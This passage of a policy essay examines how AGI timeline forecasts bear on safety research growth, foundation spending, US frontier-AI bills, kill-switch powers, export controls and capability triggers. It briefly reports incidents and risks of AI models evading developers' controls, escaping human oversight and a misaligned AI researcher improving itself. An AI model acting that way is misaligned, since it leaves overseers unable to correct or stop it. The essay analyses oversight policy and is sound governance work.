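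Cotton-Barratt's other model counts only growth. If the amount of work grows exponentially and each piece of work attracts more, adding 1% to the total today keeps it 1% higher for good, so the value of extra work depends on how much people have already done on each case. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, which gives an early-to-late value ratio of 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66. Growing the field for late arrival was therefore about one and a half times as valuable as growing it for early arrival.

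Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two and drew only the weak conclusion that people should pay more attention to early arrival. The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones in the direct model gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150.

In both models, a forecast affects the result only through the odds of early arrival, not through the median date. With a three-year cutoff, adding a slow scenario lowers the forecaster's odds of early arrival from 0.35 to 0.22, which makes early-case work about 38% less valuable relative to late-case work. Multiplying every duration by 1.6 makes it 65% less valuable, and widening the distribution makes it slightly more valuable.

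The growth model also assumes that growth continues until AI arrives. This is reasonable over decades, but with a three-year horizon the model counts people who would still be students. For a four-year training programme, a forecaster should apply the first rule above, which puts trainees' chance of being ready in time at 61% before the correction and between 67% and 98% after it.

A simpler labour model, in the comments on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier essay about spending, gives an extreme case of the argument for growth. Suppose the median AGI forecast is 2050 and the field has 1% of the workers it needs, but can grow by 20% a year if everyone concentrates on recruitment. The best schedule is then to spend all labour on building capacity until 2050, and afterwards put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

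That schedule does no safety research in the half of cases where AGI arrives before the median. It is the best schedule in the model because such a small field could rarely solve the problem in time anyway, so giving up on those cases loses little. A larger field would have less reason to give up on them. The model's author was unsure whether it represented labour correctly, and few people would want to follow a plan that accepts failure in half of cases.

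### How fast a foundation should spend

A foundation can spend its money on safety work now or invest it and spend more later. If money is useless once AGI arrives, the choice follows from the rule for plans that must finish first. Stocks have historically returned about 8.5% a year, so $1 becomes $1.28 after three years. On the original forecast, there is a 74% chance that the money is still useful then:

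1.28 × 74% ≈ 0.94.

Waiting loses about 6% before the median moves. After the median moves to eight years, the result lies between 0.93 and 1.28. The foundation can't decide from the median alone, because it should still spend now if its forecaster widened the distribution but wait if the forecaster added a fixed delay.

Real foundations also face diminishing returns, because the best projects get money first. The essay with the labour model allows for this and for uncertainty about how much research safety requires. If the median is ten years away, the best spending rate is about 5% of the foundation's money per year for the first decade. If the median is 2050, the best rate peaks at 3%, and if it is 100 years away, the best rate is zero for 50 years.

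Cook and Corlouer found much higher rates. In their model, a single funder buys research and influence, and both raise the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve: the first efforts barely help, then each one helps a lot, and eventually more effort adds little. The best average spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year, was:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
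|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | about 5% |

(For the last case, they also give 6.5%.) They estimated that the AI safety community was actually spending 3% a year at most.

Timelines affect how fast a funder should spend most when safety is hard. In that case, a funder who expects AGI soon has to spend quickly to get past the early stage, where extra money makes little difference. One with more time can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the stage where extra spending helps much more.

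The shortest timeline in the table has a 2030 median, which is eight years from 2022. A forecaster who lengthens a median from five years to eight has therefore only reached that timeline, where the best rates are 25% to 35% a year. The rates fall steeply only when the median moves out by another decade.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports having thought about some of them for only five minutes. More than half of the wealth behind the assumed budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the paper came out. The model also leaves out safety research by anyone the funder does not pay. Its authors consider this omission the model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far away.

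The direction of the result is more robust than its size. Almost every version of the model gave a spending rate above the community's actual rate. Cook and Corlouer also found few cases in which someone who expects AGI soon should save for late arrival. Spending fast despite a late median made sense in some cases, mainly when influence was essential and becoming more expensive.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder nearly certain of the later forecast would improve its results by 35% to 40% if it switched to the earlier one and changed its spending to match. Switching from the earlier forecast to the later one would improve results by about 20%. When safety is hard, however, the worst mistake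 is to be wrongly confident of early arrival.

Small changes in confidence mattered much less. A funder whose confidence in the earlier forecast fell from 60% to 40% gained very little by changing its spending, even though its combined median shifted later by about two years. A foundation that already takes both forecasts seriously can therefore ignore many widely reported revisions.

All these models assume that AGI ends, or nearly ends, useful spending. In July 2026, MacAskill and Davidson challenged this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, where they argue that large donors should spend most of their money during the explosion. Investments in AI could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and AI workers would let organisations expand without finding and training staff. If they are right, the median affects when a donor spends but gives little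 reason to hurry. They consider the case much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on lessons that people can learn only one after another in the real world, however much AI labour they can buy.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) objects that other donors' investments will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion today might provide half of this year's funding. If everyone's AI investments grow tenfold, the same donor will have $10 billion to give, but that will be only about 1% of the total in a year when others give $1 trillion. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) had already argued for giving sooner on similar grounds.

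MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might spend 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would raise that to 30% to 50%. Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments, would spend as fast as possible, because he thinks later money will arrive after people have either lost control of AI or found plenty of funding to deal with it. Carol N traces the disagreement partly to MacAskill's belief that futures without a catastrophe differ greatly in value, which would mean money could still do a lot of good late in the process.

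MacAskill and Carol N agree more about organisations that need years to grow. MacAskill thinks the best spending today is often what lets donors give more effectively later. Carol N replies that ordinary grants do this too, because new organisations need time to discover what works and earn people's trust, and donors need practice at giving away large sums. A commenter adds that pilot factories and experiments on growing crops under nuclear-winter conditions would have to be finished before AGI, because the risk of war and pandemics may rise as it approaches.

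## Laws, emergency powers and agreements: which depend on early arrival

Governments can use the same three rules as researchers and foundations, but their plans take longer to carry out. A legislature has to pass the law, an agency has to hire people to enforce it, and sometimes a rival country has to agree. Their mistakes also affect everyone, so it matters how easily a government can undo them.

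| Measure | Time to take effect | Result of being late | Ease of reversal | Effect of a later median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt a dangerous model | Days to months | Nobody can lawfully stop the model | Easy | Small |
| Access for outside evaluators | Months | Developers judge their own models | Easy | Small |
| Incident reporting | Months | Warnings stay inside companies | Easy | Small |
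| Protection of model weights | Months to years | A thief keeps the copy for good | Easy | Small |
| Agency staffing | Years | Powers exist but nobody can use them | Moderate | More likely to be ready in time |
| Treaty institutions | Years | Countries race without a way to check each other | Hard | More likely to be ready in time |
| Labour policy | Years | People lose their income before help exists | Moderate | More likely to be ready in time |
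| Export controls on chips | Months | A rival buys the chips first | Hard | May turn a good policy into a bad one |

The times are approximate and start from the day a government decides to act. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system.

The first four measures are precautions in case AGI arrives early. Under every correction except the fixed delay, early arrival remains likely enough to justify a power that imposes little burden until someone uses it.

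### Halting and testing dangerous models

Stopping a dangerous model requires a working off switch and someone with the authority to order its use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, covers both. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to stay able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

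Lawmakers can write an emergency shutdown power in a sentence, but using it takes preparation. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that someone must know what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order it, and must have tested the procedure. A company can run a shutdown drill this month, regardless of anyone's beliefs about AGI.

The hardest choice is how much evidence to require. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators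 who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Requiring a danger to be imminent can rule out halts that would be worth their cost. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, so a month without sales would cost it about $5.4 billion. A month-long halt that would avert a $1 trillion loss would be worth that cost if the loss had at least a 0.54% chance of happening. Few officials could show that a danger with a 0.54% chance was imminent.

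Safety advocates similarly complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A short time limit on each halt would protect companies from an official who panics, as the narrow test does, but would also leave the government free to act on weaker evidence.

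Evaluators need access to models that companies use internally as well as those they sell. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory, independent evaluation before internal or external deployment, citing incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. METR's investigation of Anthropic provides another reason for access to internal models, since the clearest evidence that progress had sped up came from unreleased models.

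Incident reporting is furthest along. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A delayed federal law therefore does less harm here, provided it does not override the state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them. If the state rules ended before the federal ones began, companies would have fewer duties during the gap.

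Delay is hardest to remedy when protecting model weights, because a government cannot get a stolen model back, whereas it can tighten a weak reporting rule next year. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too.

### Three bills and their timetables

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

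| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

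None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any that haven't passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day their comparison came out, most of it would not have started until June 2028. If Congress passes it in mid-2027, most of it will start at the end of 2028.

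Its sponsors do not base their case on a particular AGI date. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer calls for swift action, citing recent AI incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Some of those experts have given dates, and Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. On that forecast, most of the law would start about a year too late.

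The 18-month wait is tolerable under the forecast in the worked example, but it nearly defeats the law's purpose under the forecast of Lifland and colleagues. With a median of five years, the worked example has an 87% chance that AGI takes more than two years, so a law that starts at the end of 2028 would probably be in time. After the median moves to eight years, that chance is between 81% and 100%.

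The emergency power partly covers the gap, but the Secretary needs a way to know that a model is dangerous. If the government's evaluators start late, the Secretary will depend on company reports, state rules and outside researchers' findings for 18 months. Starting evaluator access and incident reporting at the same time as the emergency power would fix much of this, and neither has to wait for the full set of safety standards.

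The MONITOR Act's sponsor also thinks time is short. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that AI was advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed" and considered independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of his bill less than three months later.

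Drafting and introducing a bill can be quick, but enacting it can take much longer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the original FRONTIER Act, notes that the Act's sponsors took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into an introduced bill, which is fast for Congress. More than four months after its introduction on 23 July, the bill had changed substantially and was still not law.

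The executive branch can move sooner. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two members of Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An executive deadline of a few weeks suits a forecast of AGI in 2027 much better than an 18-month deadline does, but the next president can easily cancel it.

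### Slow measures that have to start now

A later median helps measures that take years, because more of them will be ready before AGI. Even so, agency staffing probably needs to start early, because the fast measures depend on it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed rule that companies must have their models tested before release. The rule would have little force until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would oversee the tests, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The proposal also relies on a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. Because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent.

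Congress could pass an emergency power in 2027 and find in 2028 that nobody in government can judge when to use it. Hiring staff who can make that judgment is easier to reverse than most laws. If AGI turns out to be far away, the staff will still have useful work, since today's models already cause incidents.

Treaties take longer. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and it came into being about 3.6 years later, in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long, the forecaster with a five-year median would give it a 66% chance of existing before AGI. If the median lengthens to eight years, that chance rises to between 69% and nearly 100%.

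That makes the agency a better investment, but whether work on it can wait depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. If a year late is nine times as bad as a year early, the agency should be ready within 1.8 years on the original forecast and within 1.0 to 4.8 years on the corrected ones. Because the agency takes 3.6 years to set up, only the fixed-delay correction leaves any time to wait, about 14 months. If a year late is no worse than a year early, work can wait 17 months on the original forecast and more than four years on the corrected ones.

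Early work on a treaty can also shorten the final negotiations. Experts from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began arguing in 1958 about how to detect nuclear tests. In July 1963, the three governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and it took effect that October. Governments that have already worked out how to verify limits on AI could also reach an agreement quickly once they want one.

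Labour policy is the easiest of the slow measures to time by the median forecast. A government can adjust benefits as job losses appear, whereas it could not recover from a missed chance to stop a runaway system. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, it will also have extra years after AGI arrives to redesign unemployment insurance or taxes, so officials should add the expected adoption lag to the median before choosing a date.

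### Pausing and pacing

The AI Futures Project wants action on the same timescale as its forecast. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. They believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position. They would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement between governments.

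The order makes sense because the pause gives time to reach the agreement. Suppose an SAR is one year away and the agreement takes 3.6 years. For the agreement to come first, development would have to stop for at least 2.6 years, or run slowly for longer. If the companies that pause are less than 2.6 years ahead of their rivals, the rivals would have to join the pause before the treaty is complete. Lifland has argued that making the risk very small would take far longer than the American lead over China, so an early informal deal between the two governments may matter more than the finished institution.

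On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something less drastic, standards that would let people "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Companies could adopt such limits without waiting for Congress, but a company that fell behind could abandon them.

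The SAFE draft would make limits of this kind enforceable. CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But if this power, like most of the others, takes effect only after 18 months, CAISI cannot use it to slow an SAR that arrives in 2027.

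California may act earlier. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans. A temporary moratorium suits an uncertain AGI arrival date because legislators have to review the evidence again before renewing it.

### Export controls

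A later median changes how valuable most policies are, but it might make export controls on AI chips harmful. The United States began broad restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in 2022. If AGI comes soon, the restrictions leave China with less computing power at the crucial time. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that if AGI comes in 2035, they may have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He reports that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but had shorter timelines in mind.

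Suppose that the controls do an amount of good B if AGI arrives within eight years and an amount of harm C if it arrives later. They are worth having if

P(T ≤ 8) × B > P(T > 8) × C, which means P(T ≤ 8) > C ÷ (B + C).

The forecaster's chance of AGI within eight years falls from 72% to 50%, whichever correction they use. If the harm is twice the benefit, the controls are worthwhile only when that chance is above 67%, so they are worthwhile before the correction and harmful after it. If the harm is half the benefit, the chance only has to be above 33%, so the controls remain worthwhile. The forecaster can get this answer from the median alone, unlike with the power to halt a model, because the assumed turning point of eight years is also the new median.

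The harm may be smaller than Ord fears. China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American export controls, and would have kept trying to replace American chips without them. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, which slows the Chinese chip industry that the chip restrictions encourage. If AGI comes early, a lead in computing power could allow American companies to slow down, or give their government something to bargain with.

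This reply has limits too, because restrictions on machines encourage China to make its own, and the early benefit depends on enforcement. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed, and Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Poorly enforced controls could give China a reason to build its own industry while still letting it buy many of the chips.

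Lifting the controls later would not undo the damage, because China would keep the factories and the engineers it had trained. Anyone who supports the controls because they think AGI is near should therefore reconsider them when their forecast lengthens, even if they keep every emergency measure.

### Rules triggered by measured capabilities

Some policies avoid relying on forecasts by tying duties to what AI can do. For example, a company might have to add security or stop training once its model passes a specified capability test. Such a rule takes effect sooner if progress is fast and imposes little burden if AGI is far away.

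But a trigger has to leave time to act. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can reliably do software tasks that take a person a working year, the task length at which Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder. If testing the models, deciding what to do and carrying it out take 12 months in total, the trigger has to fire a year before AI reaches that level.

| Task length doubles every | Doublings during the 12-month response | Trigger has to fire at tasks of |
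|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 2.2 | 11 weeks |
| 4 months | 3 | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 6 | 4 days |

The first two rates are Kokotajlo's estimates from before and after April 2026. A regulator who used the earlier estimate to set the trigger at 11 weeks would have had about nine months to respond if the later estimate were correct, and just over four months if the doubling time fell to two months.

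Progress may also speed up during the response. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, task length doubles about four times during a 12-month response, compared with three times at a constant pace. During an 18-month wait like the one in the SAFE draft, it doubles about ten times and grows more than a thousandfold. On this curve, all future doublings together take only 20 months, so no trigger could leave room for a two-year response. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but nobody knows whether that limit is above or below the dangerous level.

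Measurement takes time as well. METR needed eleven weeks to investigate the pace of progress at Anthropic. With a four-month doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by more than half during such an investigation. METR was also unsure whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If experts can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies and regulators may spend the margin arguing about it.

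OpenAI suggested measuring model capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

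Regulators can make triggers safer by preparing the response in advance, so that only the decision remains when the trigger fires. They can also limit how fast task length grows. If companies could not let it double more than once every six months, a 12-month response would span at most two doublings. Both remedies need laws and staff before the trigger fires, so a government that adopts capability triggers still has to prepare now.

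### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's proposal counts time from when a dangerous ability first appears. The first AI system with a new ability is usually expensive, and only a few companies can build it. The cost then falls until many people can have the same ability. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and wants society to use it to build defences. For example, if a leading model could find serious flaws in common software, its developer could help others fix them before criminals had a model as good.

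Nobody has to forecast when the ability will appear, but the length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose the first system costs $1 billion and the ability becomes widespread once a system costs $10 million. If costs fall to a third each year, the buffer lasts

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

If costs fall twice as fast, to a ninth each year, the time for defence lasts 2.1 years. Faster progress therefore shortens this time while new abilities appear more often. Defenders can use the new models too, which may speed up their work, but hospitals and water companies will still need time to install the fixes.

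The buffer protects against misuse by people who do not yet have the system. A thief who copies the weights gets the system without waiting, and so does everyone else if the developer publishes them. The buffer does not protect against the developer's own first model escaping control. Safeguards against that danger have to exist before the ability appears, so evaluator access and a power to halt remain necessary even with long buffers.

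### Acting without a date

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people already know enough to act. In her view, the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for years, so people should campaign for an indefinite pause on frontier development until it is safe to continue. She accepts that some policies depend more than a pause does on when AGI arrives, and that a good forecast can help with planning and outreach. But she thinks a plan that changes with every forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

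Elmore has seen people abandon projects whose impact might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out worse. They act as if nothing counts after the median forecast date for AGI. She points out that a project can do good for years before its peak, and that AGI may arrive later than the median.

One critic agreed that people plan too much around the median, but denied that everyone knows what to do. Most people who will make the important decisions, including many in government, do not share Elmore's view of the risk. The critic thought careful forecasts had already helped get their attention. Elmore replied that forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble about dates, and that elites will be more receptive once concern about AI is popular with the public.

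Her argument is strong for measures that need few resources or are already overdue. A trigger may have to be set below what AI can do today to leave enough time to respond. On software projects whose results are easy to check, AI had already passed at least the two lower triggers in the table above by spring 2026. Where that time has run out, the measured threshold a government insists on waiting for has already been crossed.

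The case for a full pause depends more on when AGI will arrive. If everyone stops for a year, AGI comes about a year later whether the median was five years or fifteen, but researchers can do more with that year when they can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If only some companies or countries stop, they lose part of their lead and have less of it left for a pause when AGI is closer. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 should want the pause now, while someone who expects it in 2040 could agree with Elmore about the danger and still prefer to spend the next few years building the means to verify a pause.
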